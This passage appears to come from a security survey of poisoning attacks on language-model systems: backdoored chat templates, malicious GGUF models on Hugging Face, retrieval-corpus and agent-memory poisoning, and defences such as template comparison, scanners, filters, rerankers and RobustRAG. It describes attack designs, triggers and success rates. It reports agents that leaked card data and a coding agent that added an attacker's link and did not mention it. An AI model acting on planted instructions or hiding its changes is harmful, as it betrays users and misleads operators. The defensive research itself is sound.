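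Fogel and colleagues also attacked two complete, unmodified agents. The first was a shopping agent built on browser-use, an open-source framework, and tested in a mock online shop. The trigger was text that appears on an ordinary checkout page, so the user didn't have to type it. In all four trials with a checkout, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing. The second agent was OpenHands, which writes software. After a common request from a developer, it added a link to the attacker's script to the web application it was building and didn't mention the link when it explained its changes. The trials were too few to estimate a success rate. Showing that the attack has no effect without the trigger doesn't require a large sample, because the model then receives the same text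 as it would from the original template.

### Leaving the trigger to the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler design in *BadTemplate*. Their altered template adds the same hidden instruction to the system prompt on every call. The instruction is to behave differently if the user's text contains the trigger, so the model has to check for the trigger, which the template's code does in Fogel and colleagues' version.

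Wang and colleagues tested the attack on text classification, such as sorting product reviews. An attack succeeds when the model puts a text containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. Some texts belong in that class anyway, so an attack with no effect still scores about 50% with two classes and 17% with six. Success rates across six open-weight models ranged from chance to 100%. For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, they put the instruction directly into the system prompt and measured success rates of at least 91%. This suggests that stronger models obey such an instruction, but it doesn't show that an attacker could plant one in a hosted model.

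This design is easier to discover because it alters the finished prompt on every call, so anyone who prints a single prompt can read the added instruction. Accuracy on messages without the trigger mostly held up, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77% to 52%, a drop that a routine set of reference tasks would reveal.

Wang and colleagues also tested another model, GPT-4o, as a reviewer. They showed it 40 poisoned templates, five times each, and asked whether the template contained harmful instructions. It flagged the template in 15 of the 200 trials and flagged none of the clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current model would probably do better, so the result doesn't rule the method out, but it is a reason to test such a reviewer before relying on it.

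### Comparing the template with the publisher's

Both designs require the attacker to change the template's text, so the most direct check is to compare it with the template the model's publisher released. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and, if these differ, shows the added and removed lines. The comparison has to use the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated in July 2025 that a repository's page can display a clean template while the file contains a different one.

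A survey in the documentation of *ggufdoctor* shows that harmless differences are common. On 3 September 2026, the tool's developers examined the 400 most downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two per uploader. They could not compare 215 with an original, often because the uploader had named no original model (71 cases) or the named one no longer existed (59). Of the other 185, 26 (14%) produced a different prompt from the original. Twenty of the 26 differed in conversations that involved tools, the kind that matters for agents, and one of the 26 came from Qwen's own developers. Uploaders change templates to work around a bug or add support for tools, and sometimes by accident.

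The survey compared the prompts that the templates produced for ten fixed conversations, not the templates' source text. This avoids false alarms about layout changes, but it would miss a dormant backdoor unless one of the ten conversations contained the trigger. A security check has to compare the source text, even though this causes more false alarms.

Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because so many organisations customise their templates. The objection is fair for a platform with thousands of templates, but the company with the support assistant runs one or two models, so a developer can read the differing lines in a few minutes.

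The company can also replace the bundled template. The llama.cpp server can load a template from a separate file, which is how Fogel and colleagues loaded the poisoned template in the shopping test. The company can keep the publisher's template in its own code repository, review and pin it like a system prompt, and load that copy. It should then retest the agent, in case the uploader's edit fixed a real bug. Neither the comparison nor the replacement helps if the publisher's own template is malicious or if someone has taken over the publisher's account.

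### Searching for the structure of a backdoor

When no original is available, a scanner can look for code that a formatting program has little reason to contain. In the typical structure Fogel and colleagues describe, the template goes through the messages, tests whether the user's text contains a particular phrase, and then adds a system instruction that did not come from the conversation. Each step has legitimate uses, but the combination should be rare.

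The open-source scanner Canary (*c4nary*) searches for this structure by parsing the template without running it. It reports strong signs as failures and weaker ones as warnings. Its developers reviewed every failure from 137,698 templates on Hugging Face and found no false alarms. Warnings take more work to review. An early version raised them for 35% of templates and a tuned version for 0.29%, which would still be about 400 templates in a collection of that size.

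The developers did the review themselves, and the absence of false alarms does not show how many backdoors the scanner missed. They acknowledge that it can miss a hidden instruction whose wording its rules don't cover. It refers templates it cannot parse to a human reviewer. A BadTemplate-style template does not check the user's words, so a scanner would have to recognise the added instruction itself. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weaker assurance than a match with the publisher's template.

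### What a sandbox stops

An older attack used templates to run code on the operator's machine. Jinja2 templates can reach Python's functions, and through them the operating system, unless the engine prevents it. Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, lists two serious flaws of this kind, one in the library llama-cpp-python in 2024 and one in SGLang in 2026. The remedy is to run the template in a sandbox, which denies it access to files, commands and the network. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Elliott describes two escapes from Jinja2's built-in sandbox, which its maintainers fixed in versions 3.1.5 and 3.1.6.

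A hidden instruction needs none of that access. The template only has to compare and join text, and a sandbox that blocked those operations would also break legitimate templates. The sandbox therefore does not detect hidden instructions, and even an engine with every patch for the code-execution flaws will pass them to the model. Operators still need the sandbox because most of the dangerous templates found so far run code.

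### How many poisoned templates are in circulation

Several people counted templates on Hugging Face in 2026, and their numbers differ widely, partly because some counted distinct templates and others counted every copy. *Trust at Inference Time* (Hodgkinson) reports a survey for the software company Splunk, and *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) gives a count for the same month. Canary's developers published an early result in *Canary* and a fuller one with the scanner. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a search of every public model repository for malicious GGUF files.

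| Date | Source | Templates or repositories | Dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Hodgkinson | About 156,000 models, reduced to roughly 50 unique templates | None |
| January 2026 | Fogel | About 2,600 distinct templates | No search |
| April 2026 | Fogel and colleagues | 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 repositories | No search |
| 2026, month not given | *Canary* | More than 130,000 templates, copies included | 24: 20 run code, 4 change behaviour |
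| 2026, month not given | *c4nary* | 137,698 templates, copies included | 28 repositories: 24 run code, 4 change behaviour |
| 26 November 2026 | Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories of all kinds | 5 malicious models |

Hodgkinson called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". His count of roughly 50 templates is hard to reconcile with the 2,600 that Fogel counted in the same month. Hodgkinson first removed duplicates and what he called structural noise, then grouped the remaining templates. If this process merged templates that differ by only a few lines, it could have hidden a ten-line backdoor, so his conclusion that the risk is unexploited is less certain than the size of the survey suggests.

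Canary's count is better evidence, because the scanner examined the code of each template. It counted 28 repositories, about one in 4,900. The share among distinct templates could be much higher. If all 28 contained different templates, they would make up almost 1% of a collection the size of the one in April. Neither figure measures attacks, since all 28 appear to be tests or research demonstrations, including the four that change the model's behaviour without running code. Canary also examined only one representative file per repository, and many repositories contain several.

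Düzgün found the method in real attacks. One uploader had published three models whose templates respond to a trigger phrase by inserting a false system directive, which orders any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another uploader had published two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows program for controlling the computer remotely, placed after the weights, where engines don't read. On 26 November the uploader changed both templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command that unpacks and starts this program. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, though Düzgün notes that fewer people may have been affected.

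Because of the delay of several days, a reviewer who checked either of the two later models only once, on 25 November, would have found a harmless template and missed the later change. The security site infosecge warns that a server that fetches a model by a fixed tag instead of its hash will silently load whatever the publisher uploads next. Pinning the hash of the whole file would have kept the earlier version in place.

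### What the platforms check

To test Hugging Face's scans, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, which they later removed. The scans raised no warning. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, whose desktop program runs downloaded models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. By the time of the 2026 paper, neither had committed to a fix.

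The security menu in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, unsafe Python files and leaked passwords, along with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, but has no entry for chat templates. The scans probably detect some templates that run code, because Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a rule for them, and the rule's number belongs to the same series as those in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, a report on the scans at Hugging Face. That rule would not detect a hidden instruction.

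By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But that day Ollama's model library still offered a file with the same hash as one from those repositories, and its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so operators have to compare the files on their own machines with the published hashes.

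## How poisoned documents reach an agent through retrieval

A company can pin its prompts and chat templates because they seldom need to change, but it has to keep updating its retrieval corpus so that the agent has current information, such as a policy page edited that morning. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus may therefore be able to add text to the agent's context. However, the retriever must first rank that text highly enough to return it, which limits what an attacker can do.

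### How the agent selects passages

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits each document into passages, for example of 100 words each. An encoder, usually a small neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train the encoder so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors in an index.

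When a question *q* arrives, the encoder converts it too, and the retriever gives each passage *d* a score *s*(*q*, *d*). A common choice is cosine similarity,

*s*(*q*, *d*) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|),

where **q** and **d** are the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and the program adds them to the context. Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

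The retriever scores a passage only by how close it is to the question, so a false passage can score as well as a true one, whoever wrote it. Because each passage is scored separately, a false paragraph on page 40 of a manual is ranked the same way as a separate document.

### What a poisoned passage has to achieve

Suppose an attacker adds one poisoned passage *p* to the corpus. Number the clean passages by their scores for the question *q*, so that *d*_1 is the best match. The retriever returns *p* if

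*s*(*q*, *p*) > *s*(*q*, *d*_k),

because at most *k* − 1 clean passages then rank above it. An attacker who wants *j* poisoned passages in the context needs the *j*-th best of them to beat clean passage number *k* − *j* + 1. To fill all *k* places, even the weakest poisoned passage has to beat the best clean one.

The model must also respond to *p* as the attacker wants, even though the context may contain *k* − 1 clean passages that contradict it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a single passage, the attack success rate is the probability that the retriever returns it multiplied by the probability that the model then acts on it.

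This example returns to the support assistant, with *k* = 3. A customer asks how to get her money back after a double charge. The attacker wants the assistant to give out a false telephone number for billing problems, and considers three possible passages. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Written by | Score | Result if the attacker adds only this passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Company | 0.81 | |
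| Help page on duplicate charges | Company | 0.78 | |
| How payments appear on a bank statement | Company | 0.70 | |
| Delivery times | Company | 0.42 | |
| A copy of the customer's question | Attacker | 0.93 | Ranks first, but contains nothing false |
| A notice with the false number | Attacker | 0.66 | Ranks fourth, so the model never receives it |
| The question followed by the notice | Attacker | 0.84 | Ranks first and puts the false number in the context |

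A passage must score above 0.70 to meet the retrieval condition. Only the last of the attacker's passages does so and also might meet the generation condition. Whether it meets the generation condition depends partly on the company's own pages. If the help page contains the right number, the model could answer with either that number or the attacker's.

### Five passages for each question

*PoisonedRAG* uses the same two-part design. The first part raises the document's retrieval score. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as this part, while one who has the encoder's parameters can search for wording that scores even higher. The second part is a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. A language model writes it, and the attacker checks that a model which reads only this text gives that answer.

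Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question collections, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They added five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions per collection, and the model received the five passages that best matched each question. When the model was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

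The researchers also tested each part of the poisoned passages alone. On Natural Questions, the retriever always returned the passages that only copied the question, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. It returned about half of the passages that contained only the false claim, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. The attacker does not need to predict the user's exact words. When GPT-4 reworded the questions after the researchers had written the passages, the success rate fell only slightly, to between 79% and 93%.

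These rates depend heavily on the number of poisoned passages. On Natural Questions, the model read five retrieved passages per question, and 96% of them were poisoned, so it rarely saw any clean text on the subject. The 97% success rate therefore mainly measures how a model answers when everything it has retrieved supports the same false claim. When the researchers let the model read more than five passages, some were clean, and the success rate dropped.

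### Fewer passages that read more naturally

Five near-copies of a question are easy to notice in a wiki, and an attacker may get only one chance to add text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limited the attacker to one passage per question, and much of the later research does the same.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, reran the *PoisonedRAG* attack with a limit of one passage on a version of Llama 2 7B, which Zou and colleagues had also tested. When every answer containing the false claim counted as a success, as in the earlier study, the success rate fell from 97% to 64%. When only answers that GPT-4 judged to endorse the claim counted, it was 48%.

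*SilentRetrieval* starts with the clean passage that ranks first for the question. It changes some of the words so that the passage can keep its rank when text is added, and a language model then appends a sentence containing the false answer. The finished passage reached the top ten for 85% of questions with the word changes and 38% without them. By the stricter count, the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time.

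Passages from *SilentRetrieval* read much more like ordinary text than those from *PoisonedRAG*. Qian measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. It averaged 28 for clean passages, 32 for *SilentRetrieval* and 413 for *PoisonedRAG*. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing marked 15% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages as suspicious, compared with 7% of the clean ones and 57% of those from *PoisonedRAG*. But the attacker needs the encoder's parameters. Average success fell to 39% against five retrievers for which Qian had not tuned the passages.

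An attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the retriever. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as news. Each poisoned passage acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly agree. Limited to one passage per question, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across four small models, compared with 22% to 46% for *PoisonedRAG* under the same limit.

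On Natural Questions, a poisoned passage ranked first for 90% of questions in the *PoisonedRAG* runs and 47% in the *ToxicRAG* runs, but *ToxicRAG* succeeded two to three times as often. Once a passage is among the top *k* retrieved, a convincing story seems to help the attacker more than a higher rank.

But the corpora in this study were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 clean passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned. MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, was a harder test. The retriever returned a poisoned passage for only 66% of its questions, and the attack's success rate was 61% to 63%. Getting poisoned passages retrieved was the main obstacle there, and it would probably be harder with a realistic corpus.

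*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim between two passages. To make a model answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, one passage states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic football tournament, and the other states that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage contains the false answer, but a model that receives both can deduce it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions from Natural Questions and 90% from HotpotQA. This is strong evidence because the researchers used the full corpora and at most two of the ten passages the model read were poisoned.

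The attacker must be able to query the target system, with up to 25 trials per question. The passages are also more suspicious than their claims alone would be, because each includes a phrase that presents it as authoritative or tells the model to connect the two. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to stronger reasoning, so a company cannot count on a better model to solve this problem.

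The table compares results on Natural Questions. The studies used different models and ways of counting success, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Poisoned passages per question | Clean passages in the corpus | Passages the model reads | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 5 | 2.7 million | 5 | 97% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, rerun by Qian | 1 | 361,000 | 5 | 48% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 1 | 361,000 | 5 | 57.5% |
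| *ToxicRAG* | 1 | 115–127 | 5 | 86–91% |
| *InceptionRAG* | 2 | 2.7 million | 10 | 88% |

### Agents that search again and act

All of these rates come from systems that search once and then answer. An agent can search several times, which gives it some protection. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, the success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. *KidnapRAG* (2026) suggests this is because an agent can compare a passage with what it has already found, discard it and look further. To get around this, the paper's attack steers the search, so that each poisoned passage leads the agent towards the next query the attacker wants.

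An agent also acts on what it reads. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies security agents that retrieve public write-ups of past vulnerabilities and use them to plan attacks. A false write-up can lead such an agent to attack the wrong target or use the wrong method, even if no human reads it.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that retrieved text can steer an agent's actions. The study tested three agents, one that planned the movements of a self-driving car, one that answered questions and one that worked with health records. The agents retrieve examples, such as earlier requests and the actions taken in response, and the model tends to imitate them. The attacker adds between 2 and 20 false examples to stores of 700 to 23,000 entries. Each false example pairs an ordinary request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop or the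 deletion of a patient's data.

Chen and colleagues used a computer search to find a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it to an otherwise empty region of the vector space. The false examples contain the same phrase, so they are the nearest entries and rank first. Requests without the phrase stay among the clean examples, and the agents' accuracy on them fell by less than one percentage point on average.

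The average success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract corresponds to retrieval. The retriever returned only false examples in 81% of runs with the trigger, while the harmful final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 63%. Some of that harm may have had other causes. In the same experiments, a rival attack on one model filled the retrieved set with false examples in only 12.5% of driving runs, yet the final effect occurred 42.5% of the time.

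The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the reported rates are out of date, but the method does not depend on those models. Its main practical weakness is that someone has to put the trigger into the request. An attacker can do this easily by writing to a public support assistant, but would find it much harder when trying to stop a particular car.

### Memories as a corpus

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. Because the agent writes these notes itself, an attacker doesn't need access to the store. It may be enough to send an email that the agent reads and records, for example as a user preference.

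In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such an instruction survives. They had an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna work through 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks, each series in one setting, such as banking or travel. During the first task, they appended one malicious instruction to one tool result and did not interfere again. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems.

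Four systems saved the instruction in some form in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from the session, saved it in 61%. How often the instruction came back in later tasks depended on how each system searches its notes. A-MEM, which searches whole session notes, returned it in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti, which stores the full session but returns only short facts about how things are related, returned it in 33%.

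When the memory system returned the instruction, the agent carried it out in 14% to 24% of tasks. Depending on the memory system, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. That range rose to 30% to 71% after another model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system.

Yang and colleagues also found that the instruction can multiply. An agent that obeys it may record having done so, then retrieve that record alongside the original note in a later session. The repetition can make the instruction look like an established practice. An operator who deletes only the first note may leave working copies behind.

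A longer history makes the attack less effective. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with the Letta system. But with Memora, the worst-affected system, 45% of runs still contained at least one success, because a small risk per task adds up over many tasks.

### Who can write, and when it takes effect

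The laboratory studies mostly assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus. For the support assistant, this is often true. Employees can usually edit the company wiki, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password. A shared drive may also be open to contractors and suppliers. If the company indexes old support tickets so that the assistant can reuse their solutions, any customer can add text to the corpus by submitting a ticket.

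An agent that searches the web reads pages that anyone can publish. Wikipedia's editors remove false claims, but an attacker may only need a claim to stay up until the site is next copied. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In a small study by Qian, reviewers thought 78% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages would probably pass review, compared with 12% of passages from an older attack.

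Researchers have studied how to get text into a corpus far more than how to control who adds it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 works. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 dealt with poisoning before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences dealt with that stage.

A poisoned passage takes effect when someone asks a question for which it is among the best matches, and that question may not come for weeks. Suppose one question in 5,000 is about duplicate charges on a business account, and the assistant handles 200 questions a day. The first matching question then arrives after 25 days on average. Until then, reference tasks on other subjects show nothing unusual.

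Xu and colleagues describe attacks that tune a passage to rank well for many possible questions about one company or subject, so the attacker doesn't need to predict a particular question. Such a passage is likely to be retrieved sooner, which gives the company more chances to notice it.

### Cases in deployed products

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's own documents, revealed content from a confidential document the company had supposedly deleted. The harm in that case was a leak, but a poisoned passage could also remain retrievable after its source document is deleted. An operator who removes a poisoned document should therefore check that the assistant no longer finds its content.

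There is also evidence of attempts outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender security team on the manipulation of AI memory for profit, which the team calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Yang and colleagues describe the report as threat intelligence, meaning that it covers what attackers are doing in practice. The phishing emails aimed at AI assistants that Barracuda found were also real attacks. When an assistant searches a mailbox, the mailbox becomes a retrieval corpus that anyone can add to by sending an email. Neither case provides a success rate comparable with the laboratory figures.

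### How far the laboratory rates carry over

A larger corpus makes the attack only moderately harder. Qian tested *SilentRetrieval* on corpora of different sizes, always with one poisoned passage for each of 3,452 questions. As the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions for which the poisoned passage reached the top ten results fell from 86% to 74%. The attack success rate fell further, from 60% to 41.5%, probably because a larger corpus also supplies better clean passages, which compete with the false one in the context.

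The size of the corpus gave little protection when Zou and colleagues tested *PoisonedRAG* on 21 million Wikipedia passages. With five poisoned passages per question, the attack achieved success rates of 94% to 100%, even though the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever.

The retrieval condition explains why the size of a corpus alone matters so little. In the example above, adding a million passages about unrelated products would leave the third-best clean score at 0.70, while adding three good help pages that score above 0.84 would push the attacker's passage out of the context. The amount of good material on the particular question matters more. A company's corpus may hold twenty pages on its best-selling product and only one on an obscure tax form, which makes questions about the form an easy target however large the rest of the corpus is.

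Company facts may also be easier to falsify than the general knowledge in these tests. Qian attributes about 18% of the failed attacks to the model relying on what it learned in training about well-established facts, such as the speed of light. A model has usually learned nothing about one company's refund limit or billing number, so it must rely on the retrieved passages.

Other differences favour the defender. The researchers knew the test questions, which have short, fixed answers, before writing the passages. Real customers ask vaguer questions and often mention several things at once. Many companies also use hybrid retrieval, which combines vector scores with an older method that matches keywords. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), this reduced the success of passages tuned only to the vector scores from 38% to zero. Passages tuned to both methods still succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases,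 though the samples were small. Results also varied with the model and the subject of the corpus.

A published rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular company. A company can learn more by copying its corpus into a test system, adding harmless marked passages on subjects the corpus covers heavily and subjects it barely covers, and asking the questions its customers ask. It can then count separately how often the retriever returns a marked passage and how often the agent acts on it.

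## Detecting and tracing poisoned documents

A company can look for a poisoned passage when it enters the corpus, when the retriever returns it, when the model answers from it, and after a harmful output. Checks at entry tend to take the least computation because they run once per document, while checks at retrieval and generation run for every question.

### Source records and write permissions

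When the indexing program adds a document, it can store a source record that lists the system the document came from, the account that last edited it, the time, the person who approved it and a hash of the text. The retriever returns passages rather than whole documents, so each passage needs a link to its document's record.

A company can base rules on a text's source record, even though the record doesn't show whether the text is true. For example, the support assistant could take telephone numbers and refund limits only from a separate collection of pages that the billing department owns. An attacker's notice with a false billing number would then have no effect, even if it ranked first in the general corpus. RAGRank, a method in the survey by Tran and colleagues, applies a less strict version of this idea by including the source's authority in the retrieval score. Neither version helps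 much if an attacker steals the password to a trusted account, because the attacker's text then has that account's authority.

Such rules are only as strong as the write permissions they depend on. Restricting edits to the few company wiki pages that state contact details, account numbers and limits is usually enough, and locking every page would stop employees from keeping the wiki current. Old support tickets belong in a separate collection because customers write part of them.

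Somebody should also review outside documents before they enter the index. The reviewer needs to see the text the indexing program extracted, since a web page can contain text that a browser never displays. Even then, a general reader will miss a lot, as the annotators did with *SilentRetrieval*'s passages. A billing clerk who knows the right number would be much more likely to catch a false one, so it makes sense to send each document to whoever is responsible for its subject.

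### Snapshots and what a hash leaves out

Unlike an approved prompt, a corpus is supposed to change. A single hash over all its documents changes whether an employee corrects a typo or an attacker replaces a phone number. Hashing each document separately shows which ones changed, but not whether the changes are harmful, so the company still has to find the harmful change among the ordinary ones.

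A snapshot, meaning a stored copy of the passages, their vectors and the index settings, allows a better comparison. Suppose an overnight update changes 600 of 40,000 passages. The company runs the past month's 6,000 customer questions through the retriever twice, once with the snapshot and once with the new index. This doesn't require the language model, so it takes little compute. Most questions retrieve the same passages both times. If 40 of the changed passages newly appear in the results, an employee can read those 40 first, alongside the questions that retrieve them and the passages they displaced.

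The comparison covers only questions like those in the log. If one question in 5,000 concerns duplicate charges on a business account, the chance that a log of 6,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^6,000 ≈ 70%.

To reduce the gap, the company can have a language model write a few questions that each changed passage would answer, then add them to the test. The company should also avoid changing the encoder in the same update. A new encoder produces new vectors for every passage and may reorder most results, which would hide the effect of the changed documents. If the poisoned passage was already in the oldest snapshot, the comparison shows no difference.

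### Filtering what the retriever returns

One obvious defense is to flag text that reads strangely. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that flagged any text with a higher perplexity than all of 1,000 clean texts. On Natural Questions, it raised almost no false alarms but missed almost every poisoned text from nine different attacks. Xu and colleagues see this as a general weakness, because many defenses assume that poisoned text looks abnormal, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus.

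*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) places three filters between the retriever and the model. The cluster filter converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups of similar passages and keeps the largest group. The overlap filter drops any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as *PoisonedRAG*'s passages do. The consistency filter has a model answer the question without the passages, then drops those that strongly contradict its answer. In the recommended setting, the consistency filter runs only when the other two disagree.

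The test used *PoisonedRAG* and GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on 100 questions from each of three collections. Each question had five poisoned passages, and the retriever returned 50 passages per question.

| Collection | Attack success rate, no filter | Attack success rate, filtered | Accuracy with no attack or filter | Accuracy under attack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
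| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

The overlap filter alone accounted for most of this reduction, cutting the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can avoid it by rewording the copied question. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this, the retriever still returned nearly all of the poisoned passages, the overlap filter removed almost none, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Running the consistency filter on every question reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the other two filters combined.

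In the same experiment, the cluster filter removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages per question but left in about half of the five poisoned ones. It must therefore have wrongly removed about 15 of the 45 clean passages. The remaining passages are usually enough to answer from. But the clusters are unreliable when only five passages are retrieved, and attacks then succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. A company whose assistant reads three passages should therefore retrieve at least ten, filter them and give the assistant the best three.

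The consistency filter checks passages against the model's own knowledge, which includes few company facts. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time and so discarded none of the 50 clean passages. It would presumably abstain on a refund limit too, which is harmless but gives no protection. AstuteRAG has a similar limitation because, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes it, it first asks the model what it already knows and then reconciles this with the retrieved passages.

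### Rerankers and attacks written for them

Many companies already run a reranker to improve their answers. A reranker is a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores the pair, instead of comparing two separate vectors. This is slower, so the retriever first selects perhaps 100 candidates, and the reranker chooses the five that the language model will read.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on ordinary questions and clean passages. They also appended the question to every candidate passage before scoring, so that a passage that already contained it had no advantage. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, with five poisoned passages per question.

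| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a passage | 67% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, which calls the correct answer outdated | 86% | 3% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, no knowledge of the retriever | 73% | 35% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 92% | 63% |
| New attack, tuned on the reranker | 82% | 72% |

The older attacks do badly because their passages were written to rank well in a vector retriever. For the new attack, Yang and colleagues used a language model to write passages in a style that rerankers score highly. If the attacker also has a copy of the reranker, a program then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the score further. Attacks designed to beat the defense largely overcome it, although an attacker without access to the reranker still loses almost a third of the success rate. The new attack was weaker on MS-MARCO, where it succeeded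 41% of the time without access and 53% with it.

Keeping the choice of reranker secret helps only a little. On HotpotQA, poisoned passages tuned on one reranker succeeded 73% of the time against that reranker and 66% against a different one. Limiting the attacker to one passage per question lowered success to 59% on Natural Questions and 32% on MS-MARCO.

A reranker is still worth having. It doesn't raise alarms for someone to investigate, and when there was no attack it improved accuracy on Natural Questions from 33% to 37%. The whole system took about two seconds per question. But the rerankers were trained on 1,000 questions from the same collections as the test questions, so a company without such training data may see a smaller benefit.

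### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads all the retrieved passages at once, a single one can dominate the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages. In one version, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so repeating a claim within a passage does not give it more weight. The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any passage.

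The result resembles a vote. For example, the support assistant could answer a question about the billing number from each passage separately, and passages that don't mention a number would not count.

| Passages retrieved | Clean, with the right number | Clean, no number | Poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | Right number wins 8 to 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Right number wins 3 to 2 |
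| 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 | False number wins 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | False number wins 5 to 0 |

Ten passages can therefore give much less protection than they seem to, because the protection depends on how many clean passages contain the answer. For an obscure subject, that may be only one. Xiang and colleagues say that if the useful clean passages don't outnumber the malicious ones, even a human couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. The last row is close to what happened in the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments.

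When clean passages are the majority, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the whole system. They mainly considered one malicious passage among ten. On a collection of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. It cut the success rates of *PoisonedRAG* and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested date from 2023, but the counting argument doesn't depend on which model is used.

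Later attacks overcame the method by getting enough poisoned passages retrieved to win the vote. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, an average of more than four of the five passages the model read were poisoned. The attack succeeded 69% of the time with RobustRAG added to the reranker, compared with 72% for the reranker alone. RobustRAG also raised the time per question from 2 to 15 seconds, because the model has to answer many times.

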